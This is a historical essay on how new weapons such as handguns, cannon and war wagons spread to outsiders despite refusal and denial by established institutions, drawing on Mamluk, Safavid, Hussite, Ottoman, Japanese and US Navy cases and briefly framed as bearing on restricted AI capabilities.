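# How new weapons reach outsiders despite resistance from established institutions, and what this implies for AI

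## What has to spread before an outsider can use a new weapon?

New weapons seldom stay with the people who hold them first. Over the last six centuries, slaves, peasants, colonised peoples, insurgents and lone individuals have obtained weapons that armies and ruling classes looked down on or tried to keep to themselves. Scholars call this diffusion, and the question now is whether AI capabilities that developers restrict will also spread.

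In Egypt around 1500, the ruling Mamluks were soldiers of slave origin, bought abroad and trained for years as horse archers. They mostly kept to the bow, and historians disagree about whether they disdained the gun or already had a better weapon. The handguns went to men of lower status. Robert Irwin, in a chapter of Winter and Levanoni (2004), *The Mamluks in Egyptian and Syrian politics and society*, lists peasants and North Africans among the recruits, and black slave gunners at the battle outside Cairo in 1517 that ended the sultanate.

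### Outsiders and incumbents

The slave gunners were marginal actors, or outsiders, meaning people or groups whom the established military or technological order excludes or keeps at a low rank. The cavalry was an incumbent institution, which is an army, ruling class, state or firm whose position depends on the existing weapons or on control of the new one. Diffusion is the spread of a weapon, along with the knowledge and organisation needed to use it, from its first holders to others.

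Whether someone is an outsider depends on the setting. The sultan was the incumbent in Cairo but something of an outsider in the Mediterranean arms trade. He imported most of his copper from Europe, Irwin writes, and his Ottoman rivals controlled Anatolia, which had the best sources of iron, saltpetre and wood for charcoal. He was delighted when Ferdinand of Naples sent him a shipload of firearms in 1482. A poor state among great powers is in much the same position.

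Some definitions of diffusion include knowledge and organisation, while others are looser. The political scientist Michael Horowitz defines it as the communication of an innovation "through certain channels over time among the members of a social system", and then asks whether a given state has adopted the innovation or not. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work objects to this yes-or-no coding, pointing out that the Vatican's Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both possess rifles, but that we can infer little about their relative power from this. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to look separately at each thing that has to spread.

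### Object, supplies, knowledge, organisation

Four things have to reach an outsider before they can use a new weapon. The first is the weapon itself. The second is a supply of ammunition, spare parts and, for later weapons, power. The third is the knowledge of how to operate and repair it, only some of which people can write down. The fourth is an organisation that can recruit, train and direct the users. A group can have any one of these without the others, as the history of the musket shows.

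Native American nations had many muskets from the seventeenth century onward. *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (Holden, 2016), a guest post that sets out the argument of David Silverman's book *Thundersticks* (2016), describes peoples who preferred muskets for close-range ambushes and for sieges of fortified settlements, and who sometimes had better guns than the colonial forces they faced. But no Native society could make guns or gunpowder, as one reviewer of *Thundersticks* notes.

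Native buyers therefore bargained, telling dealers they would trade elsewhere unless they could get powder, shot and gunsmithing on acceptable terms. They also kept several suppliers at once, whether English, French, Dutch or Spanish, so that no single one could cut them off. This worked well for long periods because the colonies wanted furs and deerskins, and colonial officials found gifts of munitions cheaper than war. According to the post, dependence on European technology did not make these nations politically dependent on European states.

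Skill was easier to acquire than gunpowder. Native men learned to make basic repairs and mould lead shot, and Origins' *“Allese Rondade”, that is to say, ‘Shoot!’*, another review of Silverman's book, mentions smithing tools archaeologists have recorded at Native camps. But these skills did not replace supplies. According to Frontier Partisans, a history blog that relays Silverman's account, the Wampanoag of New England could mend their guns better than most Native peoples could, but the colonists still cut off their munitions when war with the English broke out in the 1670s. The guest post, however, lists the same war among those in which colonial governments struggled to stop their own traders from selling to the enemy. Perhaps the supply shrank without stopping, as a blog is weak evidence for a complete cutoff.

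This kind of dependence was not limited to outsiders. The Panorama's *What a Historical Analysis of Gunpowder Can Teach Us about Gun Culture* (2023) notes that gun owners in early America generally relied on external sources for their supplies, so they had to use their guns sparingly.

Organisation is the component that buyers most easily overlook, and it does not come with the weapon. By Irwin's figures, a trained archer with a composite bow could shoot six times a minute and a man with a matchlock only once or twice, and cavalry could cover a good deal of ground while he reloaded. Armies therefore had to protect their gunners. The Spanish mixed them with pikemen and swordsmen in a formation called the tercio, and the Ottomans put theirs behind lines of carts chained together. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, credits later European victories in India and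 the Balkans to organisation, drill and professionalism as much as to technology.

How much organisation a weapon needs depends on what its user intends to do with it. An ambush at close range, for example, requires neither pikemen nor wagons. Outsiders who use a weapon for a narrower purpose than its first holders did can manage with less organisation, so a judgement that they "lack the organisation" may mean only that they are not organised like a European infantry regiment.

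### Knowledge that does not fit on paper

In 1432 or 1433 the traveller Bertrandon de la Brocquière paid a ducat in the Levant for the recipe for an incendiary. He evidently doubted that the recipe would be enough, since Irwin relates that he also took the ingredients and the wooden moulds home to France.

Gunpowder had spread through Europe in a similar way. The English friar Roger Bacon wrote down a formula between 1248 and 1267, and over the following decades, long before the printing press, scholars shared recipes in handwritten letters and through universities, courts and church channels. Making a barrel that would survive the explosion took a separate skill, and Peifer describes Flemish, German and Italian craftsmen who sold it across Christendom and beyond. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II hired German and Hungarian cannon-makers for his final assault on Constantinople in 1453. Many founders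 worked in bronze because they could use the same techniques they used to cast church bells. Irwin suspects that the Mamluks had trouble finding gun-casters partly because the Middle East had no bells to cast.

Those craftsmen carried tacit knowledge with them, skill that people learn by practice or from a practitioner and that written instructions do not convey. The term goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". He had a political purpose, arguing that if the knowledge that makes research work is personal, no state can possess it, and governments should leave scientists alone.

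The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later applied the idea to weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that someone can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means, such as a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Their paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that if designers stop work and train no successors, the weapon is in an important though qualified sense uninvented. Anyone who wants it back must then do something closer to inventing it again than to copying it.

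In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. In the 1930s the Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, yet builders elsewhere often failed until they brought in someone who had worked on one. The physicist Merle Tuve hired a Berkeley graduate for that reason. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its staff had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying to do something different from their predecessors, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the failures.

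How much skill a technology requires also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then built the skill into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train people to run. The skill barrier for outsiders can therefore fall because someone else has improved the product, even if the outsiders have learned nothing.

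### Six routes

Outsiders have obtained weapons in six ways.

- Making: German and Italian free cities were among the first to acquire cannon for their own defence, and towns that could afford it set up foundries, as Peifer recounts.
- Buying: Bedouin in Ottoman Palestine bought muskets in ports such as Acre, where, Irwin writes, Italian and French merchants seem to have traded guns for local cotton.
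- Capturing or stealing: among the Blackfeet of the northern Plains, the guest post on Silverman's book reports, taking an enemy warrior's gun was the greatest honour that a man could win in battle.
- Receiving from a patron: the Seminoles of Spanish Florida supplied guns to communities of runaway slaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016).
- Converting civilian goods: the Hussites, religious rebels in fifteenth-century Bohemia, chained carts together into forts that cavalry could not easily break.
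- Copying information: the handwritten gunpowder recipes are the early example.

Each route brings a different mix of the four components. Copied information provides only written knowledge. A captured gun comes with whatever ammunition its owner had left. A merchant can sell powder along with the musket and will come back with more. A patron can also send instructors, but can cut off all support. Weapons can also travel by more than one route. The Seminoles bought arms from Cuban and British traders before passing guns on to runaways, so a Georgia planter who wanted to disarm the runaways had two transactions to interrupt, both on Spanish soil.

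### Refusal and denial

Established institutions have resisted new weapons by declining to adopt them (refusal) and by trying to keep them from others (denial).

Within a generation, the Ottoman Empire tried to deal with the spread of muskets among outsiders and failed to get its own cavalry to use them. A decree of 1527 for Palestine addressed the Bedouin musket trade. Some of those muskets were better than the ones carried by the Janissaries, the sultan's own infantry, and one estimate put 7,000 of them in the district of Safad alone. In 1552 the commander Rustam Pasha issued muskets to his cavalry for a campaign against Persia. Many of the men promptly broke or lost them. They all complained that the powder dirtied their uniforms, and they won permission to go back to bows and arrows. Irwin takes this story from the letters of Ogier de Busbecq, a Habsburg ambassador who heard it second-hand,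 since he took up his post only in 1554.

The government issued the decree because it worried about guns in the hands of tribesmen, while its own cavalry broke the guns and would not carry them. These were different people's views, but one person could sensibly have held both, because a composite bow took years to master and a handgun very little time. A man who had already mastered the bow gained almost nothing by switching, but the gun offered a great deal to someone who hadn't. Its ease of learning therefore made it both unattractive to the cavalryman and worth keeping from a Bedouin.

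### Who studies this, and what they miss

Three groups of scholars have studied the subject, mostly separately. Social historians of firearms ask whose standing a weapon raises or lowers. Ayalon's 1956 book, the founding study of the Mamluk case, has sections on Mamluk military society's attitude to guns and on the black slaves who carried them. *Mounted Archery and Firearms*, a later essay, criticises him for examining the attitudes but neither the bows nor the guns. Political scientists of military innovation ask which states adopt a new way of fighting and how this changes the balance of power. Horowitz argues that adoption depends on money and organisational flexibility. Terrorism scholars ask which weapons groups without a state choose, and from whom they learn to use them. Horowitz's work overlaps with theirs, since his cases include suicide attacks by non-state actors as well as battleships,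 aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

All three groups face the same problem with their evidence. Few people have written about weapons that failed to spread. A list of the arms that slaves, peasants and insurgents came to use contains only successes, and estimating the odds that the next weapon will reach outsiders also requires knowing which weapons never did. Peifer describes a school of historians who argue that scholars should pay as much attention to technological dead ends as to the inventions that caught on, and he thinks the approach has considerable merit.

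Chroniclers may have left out weapons that were in use. In 1471 a Mamluk army bombarded the town of Ayntab for nine days, which we know from a judge who travelled with the general. Ibn Iyas, a civilian in Cairo whose chronicle is one of the main sources for the period, described the same war without mentioning artillery. According to Irwin, the French chronicler Froissart left the English guns out of the battle of Crécy so as not to offend cultivated readers. Smugglers and their customers had stronger reasons to keep quiet, so more guns may well have reached outsiders than the documents suggest, although the share of all weapons that spread is probably lower than they suggest.

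## Why do established forces resist weapons that work?

The best-known answer, pride, comes from the Mamluk case. David Ayalon argued in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956) that the horsemen who ruled Egypt and Syria considered guns beneath them, and that they lost their state because of this attitude. Several later historians, including Irwin, think he was wrong. The dispute matters beyond Egypt because a soldier who rejects a new weapon may be vain, but he may also lack the money for it or be right to reject it.

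### Cannon, horsemen and slave gunners

A Mamluk owed his rank to his skill on a horse. He learned *furusiyya*, the art of horsemanship and arms, on the training grounds below the citadel of Cairo. Writing on *furusiyya* covered subjects from the care of horses to military technology, and *Mamluk Furusiyah Literature and Its Antecedents* (al-Sarraf, 2004) ranks it among the most extensive fields in medieval Islamic literature. Mamluks were expensive to replace because they came from north of the Black Sea or from the Caucasus. Albrecht Fuess, in the Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *The Memory of Arabs* (2020), cites an estimate that the number of Mamluks fell from 12,000 in the fourteenth century to between 4,000 and 6,000 in the fifteenth, a time of plague and economic decline.

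The Mamluk horsemen did not object to cannon. Chroniclers put Mamluk cannon at the siege of Karak in 1342 and on the citadel of Damascus in 1352, though Fuess is a little wary of these reports and Ayalon dated the first use to the late 1360s. Chevedden (2004), in *Black Camels and Blazing Bolts*, calls the Mamluks pioneers of gunpowder artillery, although their main heavy weapon was still the trebuchet, a machine with a long pivoting arm and a sling. Siege cannon probably threatened nobody's rank, since the cavalry kept fighting as before.

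The Mamluks adopted handguns later, during a war with the Ottomans from 1485 to 1491 over Cilicia, on the coast of what is now southern Turkey. In that war they faced large numbers of Janissaries with guns for the first time. They still won the major battles. In 1486 they captured the Ottoman commander, the Ottoman sultan's son-in-law, and in 1488 they beat another Ottoman army between Adana and Tarsus. But the war exhausted them, and their own sultan, Qaytbay, began to arm infantry with handguns. Ibn Iyas dates the first use to 1490, when Qaytbay sent a force of gunners north after watching them shoot. Some of the gunners were *awlad al-nas*, the sons of Mamluks.

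Qaytbay's son al-Nasir Muhammad succeeded him in 1496 and soon needed gunners to fight his own commanders. Two senior amirs besieged him in the citadel in 1497, one in February and the other in August, and a unit of black slaves with handguns helped him win both times. The second amir had hired an Italian cannon-founder called Domenico, but fled to Syria without him. The victors cut off Domenico's head and displayed it on a pike.

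The young sultan began riding through Cairo with the slave gunners marching in front of him, which angered the Mamluk horsemen. In February 1498, according to the chronicler Ibn al-Himsi, he gave the gunners' chief, Faraj Allah, the right to wear clothes and headgear that only the Mamluk elite had worn, and to marry a white Circassian slave. The Mamluks took up their weapons and killed Faraj Allah and 50 of his 500 men, losing two of their own. The sultan's advisers then persuaded him to stop giving guns to black slaves, and he promised to sell the slaves he had.

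This did not end the practice. That August the governor of Damascus ordered the townspeople to supply him with money and black slaves, and trained many of the slaves to keep public order with firearms. In 1503 a new sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, sent 500 black slaves with guns to the Hejaz, the region of Mecca and Medina. He also founded a separate corps of gunners, the "fifth troop". Ayalon traced the name to its pay day, the fifth, after four for the other troops. Turkomans, Persians, sailors and sons of Mamluks served in it, and its first task was to fight the Portuguese in the Red Sea.

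The Ottomans attacked the Mamluks in 1516. On 24 August, at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria, Sultan Selim chained together 300 carts carrying cannon and placed some 10,000 infantry behind them, most of them Janissaries with handguns. The Mamluks had no such carts, though a Venetian consul reported that they had brought 25 to 30 cannon from Egypt. According to HistoryNet, the Mamluk cavalry still drove back the Ottoman flanks, captured seven standards and cut down some of the gunners before Ottoman fire panicked their men and horses. The Mamluk sultan, al-Ghawri, died that day. His successor, Tuman Bay, copied the Ottoman arrangement within five months, ordering 100 carts and cannon to al-Raydaniyya, outside Cairo. He lost there in January 1517, and the Ottomans hanged him in April.

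### Was the gun the better weapon?

Ayalon's argument that the Mamluks resisted the handgun out of pride holds only if the handgun was better than the bow. *Mounted Archery and Firearms* asks whether Mamluk mounted archery was in fact inferior to Ottoman firearms.

Around 1500, the handgun was probably not a better weapon than the bow for a man on a horse. By Irwin's figures, an archer shot several times as fast, and Fuess adds that the handgun was less accurate and that nobody could load one on horseback. But its ball went through metal better than an arrow did, and a recruit could learn to use it in about a week.

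The bow kept its advantage over firearms for a long time. Ostrowski's *The Replacement of the Composite Reflex Bow by Firearms* compares the two in the Muscovite cavalry of the seventeenth century, when horsemen had lighter guns. A rider with a carbine, a short musket, had to bring his horse nearly to a halt or dismount to reload, and the carbine's range was very short. A pistol gave him one shot at close quarters. A mounted archer could shoot between 6 and 15 times a minute and hit targets much farther away. The Muscovite cavalry switched to carbines and pistols anyway. An army may therefore adopt a weapon that performs worse for each soldier, so we can't predict adoption from the weapon's quality alone.

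Ayalon pointed out that no high-ranking Mamluk appears among the men who fought with firearms. Fuess answers that nobody anywhere fought with guns on horseback at the start of the sixteenth century, so giving a trained archer a gun would have meant putting him on foot and wasting his training. Black slaves were the cheapest on the market, and he argues that sultans gave them guns to save money.

In his view, shortages held the Mamluks back, and there is good evidence that al-Ghawri wanted more guns. In 1509 the sultan's architect sent him stones from Aqaba that were supposed to contain copper, but when he had them smelted they yielded almost none. Two years later a man reported finding saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, near Karak, and al-Ghawri gave him ten dinars and ordered much more of it. Venice promised artillery but did not send it. From 1507 he depended on the Ottomans, who would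 later destroy his state, for copper and wood for his war against the Portuguese.

Fuess's argument explains the sultans' behaviour well but is less convincing about their cavalry. A shortage of copper does not explain why horsemen killed fifty gunners after the sultan honoured the gunners' chief, and Fuess also thinks that race and competition for money played a part. Ayalon was not quite as single-minded as his critics suggest, since a section of his book weighs hostility to firearms against other factors.

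The defeat is weak evidence for either side of the argument about guns. The Ottomans had about 10,000 Janissaries and 50,000 provincial cavalry across their empire, so they could probably have outnumbered the Mamluks even without guns. The Damascus chronicler Ibn Tulun, quoted by HistoryNet, wrote that the Mamluks had the upper hand early in the day and were looting by noon. At al-Raydaniyya, the Mamluks had both cannon and carts and still lost.

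### The Safavids, who knew the gun and left it behind

Persia had a similar warrior class, and its rulers were interested in guns from the start. Shah Esmail first tried to buy them in 1502, soon after he founded the Safavid dynasty, according to Matthee's *The History of Firearms in Persia* (1999). Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Barut* reports that his army used a bronze mortar at a siege in 1507. Yet he used no artillery against the Ottomans at Chaldiran in 1514, and Matthee largely blames this for his defeat.

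Esmail appointed a commander of musketeers straight after the battle, and contemporary reports credit him with 8,000 musketeers by 1517 and 15,000 to 20,000 by 1522. These numbers look too high. Haneda's *Iranian Safavid Armies* describes a review of the army under Esmail's sixteen-year-old son Tahmasp, with three or four thousand gunners in a nominal total of 105,800 men, 84,900 of whom came from the tribes. The corps may have shrunk by then, but it had clearly been added to a tribal army without replacing it.

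Pride was certainly a factor. Matthee writes that mounted soldiers considered firearms beneath their dignity, and that the army filled its musketeer units with peasants and artisans, whom it treated as cannon fodder. Crow (2009), in *Introduction of firearms to the land of Aladdin*, finds the same stubbornness among the Safavid elite that Ayalon found in Egypt, but concludes that it cannot be the only explanation for the resistance in Persia.

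The Safavids faced large practical obstacles to using guns. Their cavalry fought by swift movement and surprise raids, and heavy matchlocks were useless on horseback. Cannon were hard to move because most of the country was rough and had no navigable rivers, so gunners often cast them at the site of a siege. During a campaign in 1610, they took forty days to cast four large guns. When the Safavids took Bahrain in 1603, they captured Portuguese cannon, but their experts could not make balls big enough to fit them.

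The Safavids also had less need than the Mamluks to adopt firearms quickly. After Chaldiran they withdrew to the Iranian plateau and stripped the land in the Ottomans' path, and Fuess writes that this policy kept the invaders away. The Mamluks could not retreat in the same way because Egypt had no mountains to shelter them.

The Safavids did adopt guns for some uses. They used heavy guns against fortresses, often with success, and mounted a small swivel gun, the *zanburak* or "little bee", on camels. It needed no carriage, it could keep up with an army on the move, and the gunner could fire it while the camel trotted. Their gunsmiths also made light, elegant hunting guns with ivory-inlaid stocks, which suggests that rich men objected to guns only in battle, where they found them degrading or simply inconvenient.

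### Continuous-aim firing in the US Navy

Around 1900, senior US Navy officials resisted a large improvement in gunnery for about two years, even though the navy had no mounted aristocracy. The historian Elting Morison gives the classic account in *A Case Study of Innovation* (1950), an earlier version of his essay "Gunfire at Sea".

A ship's guns roll with the ship. Before 1898 the man who aimed a gun, the pointer, set the barrel at the right height for the range and waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. He had to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Telescopic sights existed, but pointers rarely used them because the sights recoiled with the barrel and hit the pointer in the eye.

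In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British cruiser *Scylla*, noticed that one of his gun pointers was shooting better than the rest in rough weather. The man was turning his elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target, apparently without realising it. Scott changed the gears on all his guns so that every pointer could do the same. He also mounted each telescope on a sleeve, so the barrel could recoil without moving the sight, and rigged up a small moving target for daily practice. The main parts, which were the gun, the gear and the telescope, had all been on ships for years.

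Morison gives figures for the result. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, at the same range, one gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 feet fifteen times in one minute, and half of his shots landed in a bull's-eye 50 inches square. The comparison exaggerates the average gain, because it sets a whole squadron's poor day against one gunner who may have been very good, but the difference is so large that there was almost certainly some gain.

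William Sims, an American lieutenant serving off China, learned the method from Scott in 1900. He tried it on his own ship and sent thirteen long reports on it to Washington. Morison divides the official response into three stages.

- Silence: officials did not believe the claims and filed the reports, some of which cockroaches later half ate.
- Rebuttal: Sims sharpened his language and sent copies to other officers, and the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of gunnery equipment, had to answer. He replied that American equipment was as good as British equipment, that any fault must lie with the crews and the officers who trained them, and that continuous aim was impossible. Experiments had shown that five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.
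- Name-calling: officials described Sims as a crack-brained egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence.

The experiments took place on land at the Washington Navy Yard, but at sea the gun's inertia helps the crew, because the barrel tends to hold its direction while the ship rolls. Several ships were already using the method when the bureau declared it impossible. Sims eventually wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. By 1905, according to the University of Houston, continuous aim was standard in the US Navy.

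Morison thinks the deepest reason was social. "Military organizations are societies built around and upon the prevailing weapon systems," he writes, so officers sense that a new weapon will rearrange their society. After 1903 the gunnery officer, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became one of the most powerful men on a ship, and promotions soon reflected it. But the claim is hard to check, because Morison infers the motive from what happened later and allows that the opponents may not have recognised it in themselves.

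His simpler reasons have better support. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment that some of his readers had designed. The navy had also just beaten Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit.

Parts of the navy supported better shooting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) records that the captain of the *Amphitrite*, a gunnery training ship, proposed a uniform system of instruction in March 1900, and that the Bureau of Navigation ordered one that September. That bureau was one of the two that ignored Sims. The captain had asked for better training, but Sims also said that the gears and sights were bad. The most detailed resistance to him came from the office responsible for that equipment.

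### Telling the motives apart

An institution that could obtain a weapon may still refuse it for four reasons: the weapon threatens people's status, adopting it would require major reorganisation, it is immature and doubts about it are justified, or rulers are afraid to arm their subordinates. A cavalryman with any of these motives might say that guns are useless, so his behaviour is better evidence of his motive than what he says.

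If status is the motive, resistance should rise and fall with the privileges of the people who use the weapon, even when the weapon stays the same. The killings of 1498 fit this well. The horsemen had tolerated the slave gunners fighting in Cairo twice and marching at the head of the sultan's procession, but they attacked when the sultan gave the gunners' chief a Circassian wife and the horsemen's own style of dress. In Washington, the status at stake was narrower and more personal, because it belonged to the men who had designed the equipment.

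An institution that wants to avoid the burden of reorganising will adopt a weapon where it fits the existing way of fighting and neglect it elsewhere. The clearest example is the Safavids, who used siege guns and camel guns but had little field artillery. The Mamluks also used cannon in sieges for more than 150 years before they tried a line of gun carts in battle. The burden of reorganising explains much less about the US Navy's resistance, because the first step there was to change some gears and sights on its guns.

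Even well-founded doubts about a weapon should give way when the evidence changes. In the 1480s the Mamluk horsemen had very good reason to doubt guns, since they had beaten armies that included Janissaries with guns, though their sultan still concluded that he needed gunners of his own. By late 1514 they had less reason, because Ottoman guns and carts had just broken the Safavid cavalry at Chaldiran. Sultan al-Ghawri had almost two years' warning, yet he sent 200 cannon to protect the port of Alexandria, and his field army went to Syria without carts. A lack of evidence could no longer explain that choice. The Bureau of Ordnance deserves some credit for running an experiment, but it trusted its own calculation over conflicting records from working ships.

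Fear of arming subordinates is the hardest motive to separate from concern for status. Within a year the slave gunners had helped defeat two Mamluk amirs, so the men who attacked them in 1498 had reason to be afraid as well as offended, and they obtained a promise to take the guns away. But the governor who armed black slaves in Damascus six months later was a powerful amir himself, and he seems to have had no objection to slaves with guns as long as they obeyed him. The Safavids were also selective. They recruited peasants as musketeers but disarmed the inhabitants of Mazandaran when they annexed the province in the 1590s.

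## Who took up firearms first when elites would not?

Rulers who had good reason to fear armed subjects gave them guns anyway, because they needed infantry quickly and a man could soon learn to use a gun. Townsmen, hired soldiers and peasants had not spent years learning archery or riding, so they gave up little by taking up guns. This usual explanation of why guns spread down the social scale accounts fairly well for who carried them, but much less well for who ended up with power.

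### The training argument

The argument starts with training time. A Janissary recruit could finish musket training in months, while archery took years, according to figures that Chiang's *Muskets Made the Ottoman State?* takes from the historian Gábor Ágoston.

Suppose a ruler has enough instructors and barracks to train 1,000 men at a time. Over five years, he gets 1,000 soldiers if training takes the whole period, or up to 30,000 if it takes two months, provided he can pay them. The shorter training also lets him recruit grown men who have farms to go back to, and replace his losses before the next campaign.

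Horsemen gained rank and land because few men had their skill and nobody could quickly train more. Once a ruler could fill his army with gunners, horsemen had less bargaining power, even though they fought as well as before. Families who had spent money on horses, armour and training from boyhood got less in return.

One objection historians have raised is that firing a gun is only part of a gunner's job. Fuess estimated that training took about a week in the Mamluk period, far less than Ágoston's estimate of months, probably because the two were measuring different things. A week may be enough to learn to load and shoot, but not to stand in a line and reload in time with everyone else while cavalry charges. According to LibreTexts' *Gunpowder and Nomads in a Transitional Age*, the Ming general Qi Jiguang composed a song listing the loading steps in order so that his soldiers would remember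 them.

The hardest drill was volley fire, in which one row of men shoots and then reloads while the next row shoots. Janissaries were doing this at the siege of Esztergom in 1605. Ágoston suspects they needed constant drill partly because the corps had grown so fast that its skill and discipline had declined.

Money also mattered. The price of gunpowder fell by half in the last decades of the fourteenth century, Peifer writes, and without that fall it would have mattered less that firearms were easy to learn. A large army of quickly trained men needs food, wages and powder for as long as it exists.

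Infantry had beaten knights before guns mattered much. Flemish, Scottish and Swiss foot soldiers did it with pikes and halberds at Courtrai in 1302, Bannockburn in 1314 and Morgarten in 1315. The English archers at Crécy in 1346 were mostly commoners who had practised with the longbow for years, so long training did not by itself keep a weapon in elite hands. Guns sped up this change by making it much cheaper to add men who, unlike pikemen, could kill at a distance.

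### The Hussites and their wagons

The standard example of peasants beating knights is the Hussites, followers of the Prague preacher Jan Hus, whose execution for heresy in 1415 led to a revolt in Bohemia. Pope Martin V declared a crusade against them in 1420. In the usual account, Jan Žižka, a captain of the radical Taborite faction, commanded only farmers and poor townsmen, who mostly fought on foot. He had them reinforce their farm wagons with wood and metal, chain them together and fight from behind them with threshing flails, crossbows and handguns. The Hussites won nearly every major battle through 1431, when a crusading army fled at Domažlice before the fighting began.

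*The Wagenburg-warfare in the Army of King Matthias* (Tóth, 2026) explains how a wagon fort worked. The crews chose a defensible site with water, tied the front wheel of each wagon to the rear wheel of the one ahead, and dug ditches and banks around the camp. They massed crossbows and guns along a short stretch of the wall to slow a cavalry charge, and men with polearms dealt with any riders who got through. When the attackers lost their formation, the Hussites opened the wall at the sides and counterattacked from both ends, led by their few horsemen. The wagons protected the gunners while they reloaded, and probably made up in part for their lack of drill.

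Handguns and small cannon had been in general use since the 1380s, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Townsmen made up a large part of the Taborite forces, and they were used to firing these guns from their own walls.

Beňa (2025), in *Historians and Politics*, doubts much of the rest of the story. He traces it to František Palacký, a nationalist historian of the 1850s, and to Marxist historians of the 1950s, who saw the Hussites as something like a medieval communist army. The texts describing Žižka's first battles were written no earlier than the end of the fifteenth century, and their anonymous author seems to have meant them as lessons for commanders of his own day. An army from Ghent had already put cannon on carts in 1382, and the Bohemian royal army probably had war wagons before the revolt. Bohemian mercenaries fought on both sides when Poland and Lithuania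 went to war with the Teutonic Knights in 1409, and saw cannon and a rampart of wagons used there. The Hussites also had noble allies, whose armoured cavalry fought alongside Žižka in the traditional way.

This is good evidence against the idea that desperate peasants invented a new kind of war. It is weaker evidence against the claim that commoners with guns, fighting beside nobles, could defeat armies of knights, though Beňa warns that the sources are too thin to show how much the Hussites changed warfare.

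From 1426, the Hussites attacked their enemies abroad under a new commander, Prokop Holý, according to Martin Pjecha's thesis on the wars. But the factions had little in common except their enemies, and World History Encyclopedia's *Hussite Wars* describes them turning on each other as soon as Žižka had won a battle. The end came at Lipany in 1434, when an army of moderate Hussite nobles pretended to retreat, drew the radicals out from behind their wagons and beat them, as Knighton relates in *Circling the 15th Century Wagons*. After years of fighting alongside the radicals, the moderates presumably knew that the wagons were dangerous only while the men stayed inside.

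Neighbouring rulers then hired the survivors. Matthias, king of Hungary from 1458, employed the mercenaries of Jan Jiskra, a former Hussite commander. Tóth argues that the Hungarians copied the Hussites' wagons but not their tactics. At Varna in 1444 and Kosovo Polje in 1448, the Hungarian cavalry attacked first, and the wagons stood in the rear as a refuge if the attack failed. Tóth suggests that the Hungarians were attached to cavalry warfare, or that they had too few trained wagon crews. Ignorance can't be the explanation, because so many experienced captains were available.

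### The leagues that fought Nobunaga

Japan had a similar mix of commoners and minor warriors. The Ikko-ikki were leagues of True Pure Land Buddhists that included villagers, priests and local fighting men. In the 1570s they fought Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who was bringing central Japan under his control. Their best-known gunners came from Saika, on the coast south of Osaka, where men hired themselves out as musketeers. Japanese smiths had been copying Portuguese matchlocks since the 1540s, so the gunners did not need foreign suppliers.

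The leagues held a fortified temple at Osaka for about ten years, but Nobunaga also had guns, and he had far more land from which to draw men and food. The temple surrendered in 1580. Later rulers disarmed the villages. According to LibreTexts, the samurai kept their privileges until the nineteenth century, hundreds of years after firearms arrived.

### Ottoman musketeers between contracts

The Ottoman Empire is the clearest case of a government arming people it could not then disarm. Its provincial cavalry held estates (*timars*) in return for military service. During the long Persian wars of the late sixteenth century, many of these horsemen stayed away from campaigns, so the government hired more soldiers for wages. Provincial governors began to keep far more *sekban*, musketeers from the countryside, than the law allowed. A war with the Habsburgs from 1593 to 1606 further increased demand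 for men with guns.

Members of the ruling family also competed for such men. According to Chiang, before Selim II became sultan in 1566, he and his brother each enlisted large numbers of militiamen and landless cavalrymen and promised them entry to the tax-exempt military class. The brother lost, and his disappointed supporters turned to pillaging.

When musketeers' contracts ran out, they usually stayed together under the same company commanders and looked for work with a governor, according to a passage Chiang quotes from a book by Halil Inalcik. If they found none, they took money and food from undefended villages and towns, and government troops hunted them as *celali*, the name for rebels in Anatolia. This kept happening, especially in wartime, because the sultan could not do without musketeers. Inalcik also studied the social and political effects of firearms in a chapter of Parry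 and Yapp (1975), *War, technology and society in the Middle East*.

A discharged company therefore had most of what an outsider needs, including weapons, trained men and an organisation with its own officers. It lacked regular supplies and pay, so it turned to robbery. Savaş Yılmaz finds that some landholders sheltered bandits from their pursuers on their estates and let them grow stronger.

The worst of the Celali revolts lasted from 1596 to 1610. Bands of musketeers, dispossessed cavalrymen and peasants beat provincial forces and besieged towns, and so many villagers fled to fortified cities that people called it the Great Flight, according to MyHistorian's *Celali Rebellions*, an unsigned web history.

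Guns were not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. White, in *The Climate of Rebellion in the Early Modern Ottoman Empire*, traces the outbreak to drought during the Little Ice Age, a period of unusually cold and unstable climate. Drought can explain why so many men turned to robbery, but their guns and military experience also help explain why the army found them so hard to defeat.

Many of the rebels wanted their jobs back. The sociologist Karen Barkey, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Celali rebellions*, calls them "rogue clients" of the state who were after its resources. The government bargained with some of the leaders and crushed others. It had armed the rebels because it needed them, and they could not easily live without its wages, so neither side had much reason for a complete break.

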